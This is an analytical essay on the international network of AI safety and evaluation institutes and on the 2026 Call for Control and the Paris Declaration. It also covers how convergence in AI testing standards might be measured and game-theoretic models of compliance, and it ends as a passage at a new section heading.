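# Voluntary international networks and AI safety standards: convergence in practice or agreement on paper

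## What voluntary regulatory networks are, and the one for AI

A voluntary regulatory network is a standing group of regulators, government testing institutes or standards bodies whose agreements do not legally bind its members. Officials from the member bodies meet, compare how they work, write guidance and sometimes run joint projects. Each member then decides what to do with the results. Competition authorities and bank supervisors have worked this way for decades. In artificial intelligence, the main example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which has ten members and began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for doing so, usually without regulatory power.

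### Networks, treaties, standards bodies and pledges

It is easy to confuse a voluntary network with other arrangements that also produce international agreements about safety:

- A treaty body rests on an agreement that states have ratified and that binds them in international law, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does.
- A formal standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes detailed technical documents after a fixed procedure of drafts, comments and votes, and anyone may use or ignore them.
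- A company pledge is a promise that firms make about their own conduct, such as the safety commitments that AI developers gave at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

A standards organisation can adopt a network's guidance, and a government can make it binding by writing it into law, but the network cannot take either step itself.

Voluntary networks are a weak form of cooperation, but Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that such networks suit AI better than a central authority would. The paper responded to calls from the UN Secretary-General, OpenAI's founders and others for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their reasons are that developers understand little about how their models work, models keep changing after release, and no single government or body has the expertise to keep up. Several overlapping groups can try different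 approaches, and the others can continue if one fails. They add that governments with similar security interests can cooperate most deeply, while a group with a wider range of countries has to settle for narrower common ground.

Kerry and colleagues take as their model the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on protocols from a loose collection of organisations. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a computer must follow the internet's protocols to connect, while a testing institute can ignore a network's guidance and carry on much as before. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that AI raises far broader policy questions than getting machines to exchange data. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, looks to aviation instead, and credits the single framework that governments built from 1944 onwards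 with part of the long fall in accident rates. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, still counts the network for AI among the most tangible results of the AI summits.

### Standards, and degrees of lining up

A technical standard is a published specification or procedure, detailed enough that people who have never met can do the same thing in the same way. Some standards describe a product, such as the dimensions of a plug. Others describe a method, such as how to measure lead in drinking water. Most standards for testing AI models are of this second kind. A standard has no legal force of its own, but it gains some when a law or contract refers to it.

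Countries can share a standard and still use it quite differently. Suppose that institutes in Canada and Japan both want to know whether a new model can break into a computer system without help. Under identical rules, which are the most demanding and rarest option, both countries would apply the same test, the same threshold, and the same consequence for a model that crossed it.

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own test but accepts the other's result in place of its own, so the developer is tested only once. Each side has to trust the other's competence and has to grant something that depends on the result, such as a licence or permission to sell. An institute that approves nothing can save itself work by relying on another institute's findings, but it has no requirement to waive.

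The least demanding option is for each institute to run its own test for its own purposes, but to fix and report enough of the set-up that a reader can compare the two results. This matters because small choices in an AI test can affect the results more than the differences between models do. Suppose the model succeeds in 20% of single attempts at the break-in. The Canadian institute allows one attempt and reports 20%. The Japanese institute allows ten and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both institutes have measured the same model correctly, but a minister who saw only the two figures would think one had found something alarming that the other had missed.

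Two governments can measure the same way and agree that the figure is 20%, but still disagree about whether 20% is too much, which is a political question.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The Network came out of a series of summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and set up an AI Safety Institute. Other governments then set up their own. At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a group of governments issued a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Officials met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and launched the Network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China took part at Bletchley but is not a member.

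Further summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the name changed from Safety Summit to Action Summit and then to Impact Summit. The summits also gathered more signatures. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 91 endorsements within days of the New Delhi summit's close. The Network stayed at ten members. This roughly matches the trade-off that Kerry and colleagues describe between a small group for detailed work and a large one for general statements.

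What did the ten undertake to do? In their founding mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- common best practices for testing, which might include joint tests and the exchange of results from tests at home;
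- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting what a test has found;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, through information and technical tools that they can use.

The wording is very cautious. Members "plan to" do each of these things, and all four paragraphs contain the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". On testing, they plan to "work towards building" common practices. The statement sets no deadline, does not require members to report progress, and has no procedure for dealing with a member that does nothing. Its stated aim is "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance, together with principles and practices that are "interoperable", meaning they work together without being the same. It does not mention identical rules or mutual recognition. In the terms used above, the members were aiming at comparable results.

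The members could hardly have set a more ambitious goal, since the statement describes them as technical organisations and most have no authority over companies. The exception is the European Union's member, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The other institutes depend largely on what developers agree to show them, and sometimes on what a third party will tolerate. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report of 11 October 2026 that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release, and then withdrew the request. If that is right, one member's government nearly cut off another member's early access just by asking, and nothing in the mission statement prevented this.

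### The change of name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name that includes "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Officials now shorten it to NAAIMES. The UK's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) earlier that year, became Network Coordinator. The official reason, given in the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* of 9 December, is that the new focus reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that the members want the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* repeats that account fairly closely, presenting the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable testing and away from a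 "narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks".

*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the Network's name change from a draft document, and its headline presented the change as part of a trend. The US had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The consortium of companies and universities attached to CAISI also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the American renamings as a continuing shift away from safety under President Trump. Most criticism of the Network's own new name has been similarly indirect.

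The network's texts partly support the critics. The 2024 mission statement was about risks and how to "minimize harm". The December 2025 release uses "safety" only in the network's old name, never uses "risk" or "harm", and quotes a minister on trust as the basis of progress. Two months later, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed, all about how to test well. Its open questions included whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. It is surprising that this was left open, since the network's founders had met to address the risks of advanced AI.

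Still, a name is weak evidence of what evaluators do in practice. The same list recommends that they state their purpose, publish their methods and give uncertainty estimates, which anyone concerned about dangerous capabilities would also want. The name may also have brought a practical gain. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, explains American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An administration with those aims may find it easier to belong to a group devoted to measurement than to one devoted to safety, and without the United States the Network would lose the country where most of the leading developers are based. This is an inference from the timing and the language, and the official explanation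 does not mention it.

The formal arrangements have barely changed since then. In July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members that launched the Network. In February AISI had called itself Network Coordinator "in 2026", which suggests that the role has a limited term, but no successor seems to have emerged by late 2026. The Network's mandate is still the science of evaluation. Members completed their first guidance document in July and said that they would next work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

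But the list can stay unchanged even when a member gives the others very little to compare their own results with. The American member has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

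The most prominent recent endorsement came on 9 November 2026, when nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed a text in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (those at or near the highest current capability) and managing their risks, and names loss of control among the dangers. It recognises the part that the Network "can play" in making methods and results more comparable. The signatories, at least, are using the language of risk again, but Canada, France, Japan and the UK are the only Network members among them. The text gives the Network no new task, money or authority. The next day, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth.

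CeSIA's complaint would apply to every document discussed here, but it settles little by itself, because rules can change how people work without penalties and can fail to do so even with them. After two years the Network has a stable membership, a mission statement, a coordinator, a list of agreed principles, a first guidance document and the good opinion of nine governments. All of that could exist even if the institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa tested exactly as they would have anyway and no developer altered a release. Judging whether such a body has changed anything therefore requires other evidence.

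## Deciding what would count as convergence

Convergence means that differences between members' rules, practices or results shrink over time. To judge whether a network has produced convergence, an observer must first decide what to compare, because governments can agree completely in a communiqué while testing AI systems in very different ways. The levels below run from the easiest kind of agreement to the most demanding.

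| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Members have put their names to a shared aim | The signed text and its list of signatories |
| Specific text | Members have agreed on wording precise enough to follow or break | A document from which an outsider could tell whether an institute had complied |
| Adoption | A member has put the agreed practice into its own law, guidance or procedures | The member's own document, set beside the previous version |
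| Implementation | Staff do in daily work what the adopted document requires | Test records, or a check by someone from outside |
| Results | Members who examine the same thing get closer answers than they used to | Repeated tests of the same models by several members |

A statement or a specific text can show agreement but not convergence, because a shared text is the same for everyone who signs it. Differences between members can shrink only at the other three levels. Members may also skip levels, as when two institutes copy each other's methods without a signed agreement.

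### How each level can mislead

A long list of signatories makes a statement look more significant than it is. The United States and China both joined the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, and AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. The generic wording probably helped bring both countries in, because governments can easily sign a text that doesn't commit them to anything specific.

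A text can be detailed without being precise. After the Seoul summit in 2024, ministers published criteria for judging the risk of frontier models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* quoted the statement that these criteria "may include" a model's capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse, among other things, and found that it lacked specificity. A government could consider none of the listed items and still act consistently with the statement. One test of a text is whether two strangers, given the text and an institute's report, would agree on whether the institute had complied. "Report the success rate over ten independent attempts" passes this test, but "use robust methods" does not.

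A government's announcement that it has adopted a network's guidance does not prove that anything changed. Its manual may already have contained the same rule, perhaps because its officials drafted the guidance, or the government may have adopted the title and left out the difficult paragraphs. Comparing the old manual with the new one would show either problem.

Some definitions of success stop at this level. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries write the same standard into their regulations. They use "harmonisation" and "interoperability" to mean much the same thing, simplifying a crowded field of rules. This definition suits a company working out which rules to follow, but two countries could meet it in full while their inspectors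 did quite different things.

Implementation is harder to see from outside, which is why assessors of national money-laundering controls rate compliance on paper separately from actual effect. An institute whose manual requires ten attempts can run all ten and still put little effort into capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do, and its records would look perfect. An institute can also take more care over the reports it knows outsiders will read, so a sample that an outsider picks is better evidence than a questionnaire that the institute fills in.

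A single comparison of two institutes' results is weak evidence for or against convergence, because chance has a large effect on the figures. Suppose both institutes run exactly the same test on a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts, and each makes 50 attempts. The standard error of each figure, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two figures is √2 times as large, or about 8 points. So institutes with identical methods would report figures at least 8 points apart roughly a third of the time. Institutes with different methods can also agree by luck, or because the test is so easy that every model scores close to 100%. An observer therefore needs repeated comparisons across several models.

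### Whether the network caused the change

Even if the differences have shrunk, the network may not be the cause, since they could have shrunk without its members ever meeting.

A large jurisdiction's law can produce convergence. If the European Union required developers to submit a particular kind of test report, a developer would probably send the same report to Ottawa and Tokyo, and the institutes there might begin to work from it. Market pressure can also produce convergence, since a developer that works with several institutes saves money by offering them all the same software, access and testing period. An engineer who moves from the British institute to the Singaporean one takes her methods with her, and two institutes that hire the same contractor may end up with the same test.

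In an invented example, a group of institutes inside a network and a group outside it test the same models, and do so again three years later. The "spread" is the average gap, in percentage points, between the success rates that two institutes in the same group report for the same model. It falls from 10 points to 4 among members and from 10 to 6 among non-members.

(10 − 4) − (10 − 6) = 6 − 4 = 2

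The network can account for at most 2 of the 6 points, because the fall among non-members, which belonged to no network, was 4 points. Even the 2 points can be attributed to the network only if the two groups were comparable and did not influence each other. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

Both conditions could easily fail. Governments that join a network may be richer or keener than those that stay out, and their spread might have fallen faster anyway, in which case even 2 points is too high. Or governments outside the network may have read its published guidance and followed it. The network would then have caused part of their 4-point fall, and 2 points would be too low.

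For AI, even finding a comparison group is difficult, because a country without a testing institute has no results to compare. In November 2026, the Netherlands was still looking into whether to set one up, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). An observer could instead compare subjects across the same ten institutes. If their results have moved closer together on subjects where the network issued guidance than on subjects where it issued none, shared staff and market pressure are less likely to be the whole explanation. They are still possible explanations, since members may write guidance first on the subjects where agreement was coming anyway. Dates also help, because the network can't have caused convergence that happened before its first meeting.

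### Converging on a weak standard

A small spread also does not show that the common practice is good. The Canadian and Japanese break-in tests gave results of 20% and 89%. If the Japanese institute cut its attempts from ten to one to match the Canadian test, the 69-point gap would vanish. That would fully meet the definition of convergence, but neither government would know that an attacker with ten tries gets in 89% of the time.

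Networks that decide by consensus are prone to this, because each member can limit the text to what it is already able or willing to do. This can happen without bad faith. For example, an institute with a small staff may be unable to promise ten attempts on every model.

Faveri and colleagues list the usual arguments for common rules, including easier international trade, lower barriers for new companies and an end to firms seeking out a convenient regulator. Even a lax rule would deliver all of these if every country shared it. An observer therefore has to record both how far apart the members are and how demanding their common practice is compared with the best that any member did before. Some differences may be worth keeping, since a second institute with a different test can find problems the first one missed.

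### The Call for Control of September 2026

Governments issued two prominent statements on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Both contain some clauses that an outsider could check and others that would be impossible to violate.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first on 21 September, around the UN General Assembly. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

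- Nordic and Baltic countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and its prime minister), Iceland, Latvia and Norway.
- The rest of Europe: Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Commission.
- Elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, which may reflect a late signature or Finland's two names. She also listed the main countries that had not signed: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. South Korea did not sign either, so only half of the Network's ten members did.

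In the first demand, which made headlines, the leaders call for companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and for qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. The testing is part of the companies' own protocols, so a company that ordered its staff to test every model before release and hired an outside evaluator could reasonably claim to have met the demand. The word "mandatory" therefore places no duty on the leaders who signed the document. In the clause about governments, they ask for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise for countries in every region. They do not ask for a law that requires tests, although they, unlike companies, can pass laws.

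The third demand is that UN member states "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Such a body could do far more than the Network can, but states could meet the demand to explore it just by holding a seminar. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement creates no agency or testing regime and leaves the thresholds undefined.

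The sponsors also had different institutions in mind. Stubb would personally prefer a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not stop the initiative, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre wanted more involvement from the G7 and the G20, which he considered more focused. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a global body for "technological stability". In the same article, Støre recalls that Carney agreed by message within ten minutes. This quick reply shows real political interest, but also that a signature at this level requires little preparation.

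The Call was followed mostly by more statements. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it on the day of its launch. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, and many analysts quoted by Reporter.gr doubted that a standards body could achieve much without Washington and Beijing. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy by 12 October. It is unclear whether the Call prompted this, and a strategy in preparation does not yet count as adoption. Still, seven weeks is very little time for a legislature to act, so the lack of new testing laws by early November is weak evidence of failure.

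Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thought the leaders had the wrong priorities. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could act against developers now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws on hacking. In terms of the five levels, he wanted governments to implement the rules they had already adopted before agreeing on new ones.

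### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The second statement came out of a meeting that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened on 9 November. The Paris Declaration cites the Call as part of its groundwork, but companies signed it as well as governments. Government.nl lists these signatories:

- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
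- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Any count of signatories needs a date, because the text is open to new ones. An earlier list from the Canadian prime minister's office, in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), lacked Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but included a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US Treasury secretary attended, however, according to the French account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Canada is the only Network member that signed both the Call and the Declaration,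 while South Korea and the United States signed neither.

The signatories' firmest promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability" and to create a shared repository that anyone can consult. The text does not qualify this promise with "where appropriate", and outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists. But the text names no date, host or format, and it appears to let each publisher decide what is sensitive. Publishers are most likely to withhold findings on the signatories' main concerns, which are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. A developer could also copy documents that are already public into a new template. Two institutes' results for the same model, published side by side with the number of attempts stated, would be much better evidence of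 convergence.

The clause on independent evaluation is far looser. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer can keep this promise by giving evaluators the same access it gave them the month before. Five governments that had called for mandatory testing in September (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed this wording in November. Governments probably accepted the softer language to get the companies to sign, though no participant seems to have admitted it. The qualifiers are missing from ABC Color's summary of the French account, in which developers simply undertake to make evaluation by independent experts possible.

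Other clauses need the same care:

- *Compliance.* The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Each country keeps its own standards under this clause, so everyone could comply strictly while the differences stayed as large as before. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).
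- *Incidents.* The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening the reporting of serious incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. It is hard to imagine conduct that would break this.
- *Shutdown.* Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is a plain promise, but checking it would require access to the companies' systems.
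- *Whistleblowers.* Governments commit to offering confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. An employee could find out in an afternoon whether her country has one.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents. He told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such a text "will never work" without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews observed that the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a priority of the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027, which provides a date for checking progress. If two governments have published results for the same model in the same format by then, the promise on publication will be more than a statement.

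## Working out whether members have a reason to keep the agreement

Governments will be much more tempted to break the Paris Declaration's promise on independent evaluation than its promise on a common format for test findings. A government loses very little by publishing in the agreed format, but if it holds back its own companies' models for outside checks, another country's companies may release first. Scholars of international regulation have argued for more than twenty years over how much this difference matters, and two small games with invented payoffs show most of what they disagree about.

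### Persuasion without force

*A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) makes the best-known case for networks. Officials in a network can only persuade each other, but an official who is persuaded can then use whatever legal authority her office has at home.

Slaughter describes several ways this persuasion works. Members pool information, and a careful survey of practice in many countries is more credible than one agency's opinion. They learn which colleagues are competent and keep their word, which makes reputation matter. In small groups that meet often, they also pick up shared norms they would be embarrassed to break. Many of her examples involve a strong agency exporting its rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year, and when a partner agency lacked the legal powers to cooperate, the SEC generally asked it to seek new legislation.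 Regulators may also learn how others work and then keep their own rules for better reasons, which Slaughter calls "informed divergence". A network that achieved only this would be useful but would not produce convergence.

She acknowledged that a bad reputation brings embarrassment but no direct sanction, and that governments are reluctant to expel one another. She had more hope for strict admission criteria, which would give outsiders a reason to reform before joining. Much of this was a proposal for what networks could become, and she left it to others to test her claims on particular networks. AI adds a difficulty because most AI safety institutes have little authority at home. If the Japanese institute convinces the Canadian one that a test is necessary, the Canadian institute still has to convince its government or the developer.

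Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, was much more sceptical. He argued that networks can solve fairly simple coordination problems, but are less likely to succeed when members disagree over who bears the burden or can gain by breaking the agreement. He gave his reasons in a summary with the same title for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009). Regulators answer to legislatures and industries at home, so they cannot just choose what would be best for the world. They are also specialists, so a securities regulator cannot offer a concession on fisheries to get one on disclosure. Members therefore tend to weaken the text or accept the version that a powerful state prefers. Afterwards some apply it loosely, and the network has no means of checking or punishing them.

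Verdier's cases include successes. Securities regulators in developed markets worked together against fraud, and competition authorities reduced delays in reviewing international mergers. Cooperation with offshore financial centres went badly because many of them attract business with lax rules. He also thought national regulators had gradually loosened the Basel bank capital rules under pressure from banks.

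David Zaring defended networks in a reply, Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. He credited them with bank capital standards, mutual recognition in drug regulation and accounting standards. He also asked whether networks fail more often than treaties and international courts, and why anyone should look down on coordination when people enter most contracts for mutual benefit. But he conceded that the main financial networks had done almost nothing in the 2008 crisis, and he gave networks only qualified support. In a rejoinder, Opinio Juris' *Response to D. Zaring* (2009), Verdier suggested that reciprocity, including mutual recognition between pairs of countries, might be more promising in many areas.

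Zaring's comparison with treaties is fair. His list is less convincing, because Verdier did not deny that networks produce standards but asked whether members keep them when doing so hurts their interests. In another paper that year, *What Makes Networks Effective*, Zaring (2009) acknowledged that scholars had not explained why some networks succeed and others fail, or agreed on what success means. Members' incentives are at least part of the explanation.

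### Choosing a test format

Suppose Canada and Japan want to report their test results in the same format. Canada already uses format A and Japan uses format B, so each would prefer the other to switch. In the table, Canada's payoff comes first. The numbers are invented and stand for how much each government values each outcome.

| | Japan uses A | Japan uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Canada uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
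| Canada uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Canada and Japan agree on A, Japan gets 2 and would have preferred B. But if Japan alone went back to B, its payoff would fall to 0. Japan therefore keeps the agreement without any monitoring, and Canada would do the same if they had agreed on B. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

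The hard part is agreeing on a format in the first place. Let p be the probability Canada assigns to Japan using B. Canada expects 2p from choosing B and 3(1 − p) from choosing A, so it should choose B once p is above 0.6. A network can help without threatening anyone. It only has to make Canada more than 60% confident that Japan will use B, and a published guidance document or a joint test might be enough. If each country instead picked its own favourite 60% of the time, independently, they would match in only 48% of cases and get 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 either would get by permanently accepting the other's favourite.

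Ahdieh (2015) later defended networks on this basis in *Coordination and Conflict*. Verdier had treated disagreement over which standard to choose as a reason to expect failure. Ahdieh replied that such disagreement gives neither side a reason to break an agreement once it is made. He borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies in a limited war may stop fighting at a river because each expects the other to stop there. Ahdieh is right about this game, but he shows only that an agreement would last. Two governments that each hope the other will give in can hold out for years before agreeing.

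The game also assumes that both countries care equally about matching, but *International regulatory interaction*, a paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, argues that one state may want a common outcome much more than another. Suppose Canada gets 2.5 from format A even when it uses A alone. It will never switch to B for a payoff of 2, so Japan's best response is to adopt A, and the two countries converge completely without Canada changing anything.

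In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner summarises his book *All Politics Is Global*, which argues that in much of global regulation, governments with large markets set the rules that others follow. When he wrote, those were the United States and the European Union. Common rules emerged when both wanted them and could adjust cheaply. When they disagreed and change was expensive, as with genetically modified crops, each promoted its own standard and the rest of the world split between them. On this account, a network's guidance may only record what its most powerful members had already decided.

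In *Three Pathways to Global Standards*, Gadinis (2015) gives the network itself a larger role. He notes that scores of governments have written non-binding standards into their own law, and argues that each country that joins a network makes it more attractive to the next. Both accounts could explain the same wave of adoption, but the order in which countries adopted the standards, and whether the largest countries changed anything, would help to tell them apart.

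### Requiring costly checks before release

Suppose two governments, each home to an AI developer, agree to require three months of outside checks before a new model's release. The checks make everyone safer, but a developer that skips them gets to market first.

| | Second government requires checks | Second government skips them |
|---|---|---|
| First government requires checks | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
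| First government skips them | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A government that skips checks gets 4 instead of 3 if the other requires them, and 1 instead of 0 if the other skips them too. In this prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both end up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both required checks. A joint statement doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of the numbers in the table.

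A penalty can change the numbers. Suppose a government that skips the checks faces a penalty F, and others detect the breach with probability q. Its expected payoff against a government that complies is then 4 − qF, compared with 3 for complying. Skipping stops paying when

4 − qF < 3, which means qF > 1.

The condition is the same if the other government skips, since 1 − qF then has to be below 0. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty has to be greater than 4. With certain detection it still has to be greater than 1, so even perfect transparency is not enough if the penalty is small. Slaughter's argument about reputation is, in effect, that embarrassment among colleagues can be a large enough penalty. That is plausible when the temptation to skip is small, but much less so when a government thinks its leading industry is at stake.

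Oil tankers show how much both terms can matter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, draw on Ronald Mitchell's history of the tanker rules. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 required special ballast tanks, which are far easier to check than a discharge in mid-ocean. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

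Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of losing future cooperation can replace a penalty. Suppose both comply until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both skip the checks forever. Let d be the weight that a government puts on the next period compared with the present one, and let n be the number of periods before the other side detects cheating. A government that always complies gets

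3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A government that cheats gets 4 in each of the first n periods and 1 in every later period, which adds up to

[4(1 − dⁿ) + dⁿ]/(1 − d) = (4 − 3dⁿ)/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as breaking the agreement when 3 ≥ 4 − 3dⁿ, or dⁿ ≥ 1/3. If d is 0.9, the agreement can survive a delay in detection of about 10 periods, or two and a half years if each period is three months. If d is 0.7, it can survive only 3 periods, or nine months. A government may have a low d if it faces an election, expects the agreement to collapse anyway, or thinks that fast progress in AI makes an early lead unusually valuable.

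Both limits are optimistic, because they assume the harshest possible response. Ending cooperation would also cut the responding government's own payoff from 3 to 1. In a group of ten, it would punish the eight other members who had kept the agreement. And a government that requires safety checks because it thinks they prevent disasters is unlikely to abandon them just to punish another government.

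### Why good compliance can mean little

Many international agreements have no serious penalties, and states comply with most of them anyway. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded that enforcement matters little. In their view, most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of capacity or unexpected economic and social change, so discussion and technical help work better than punishment.

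Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it proved. They compared states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time, which may play no more wrong notes than before, but only because they have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to sign, and they avoid agreements they expect to break. An assessor therefore needs to know an agreement's depth, which Downs and colleagues measured by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

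A member can usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement. In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of cooperation as the cuts deepen. The same happens in the game of costly checks. If the only member to skip gets 6 instead of 4, the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 3/5, and the longest tolerable delay in detection falls from 10 periods to 4 at d = 0.9, and from 3 to 1 at d = 0.7.

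Their historical evidence is suggestive. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made it easier to retaliate against violations. The main arms treaties at the end of the Cold War don't fit the theory well, since they required deep cuts but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system makes those cuts look deeper than they were. They may be right, but it is then hard to see what could refute the theory, because any deep agreement that survives without penalties could be explained as something the states wanted to do anyway.

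Their question is still the right one to ask about the AI Network. Its mission statement is so loosely worded that an observer would learn nothing from perfect compliance with it. The guidance that members completed in July 2026 is more specific. It has no depth if all ten institutes already worked as it recommends, but it has some if, say, three of them had to rewrite their procedures and retrain staff. In that case, their compliance would be worth measuring.

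### Which AI tasks resemble which game

The Network and the autumn declarations cover several kinds of work, and members have different reasons to keep their commitments on each. The sorting below is an inference from those incentives, because governments do not publish what they expect to gain or lose.

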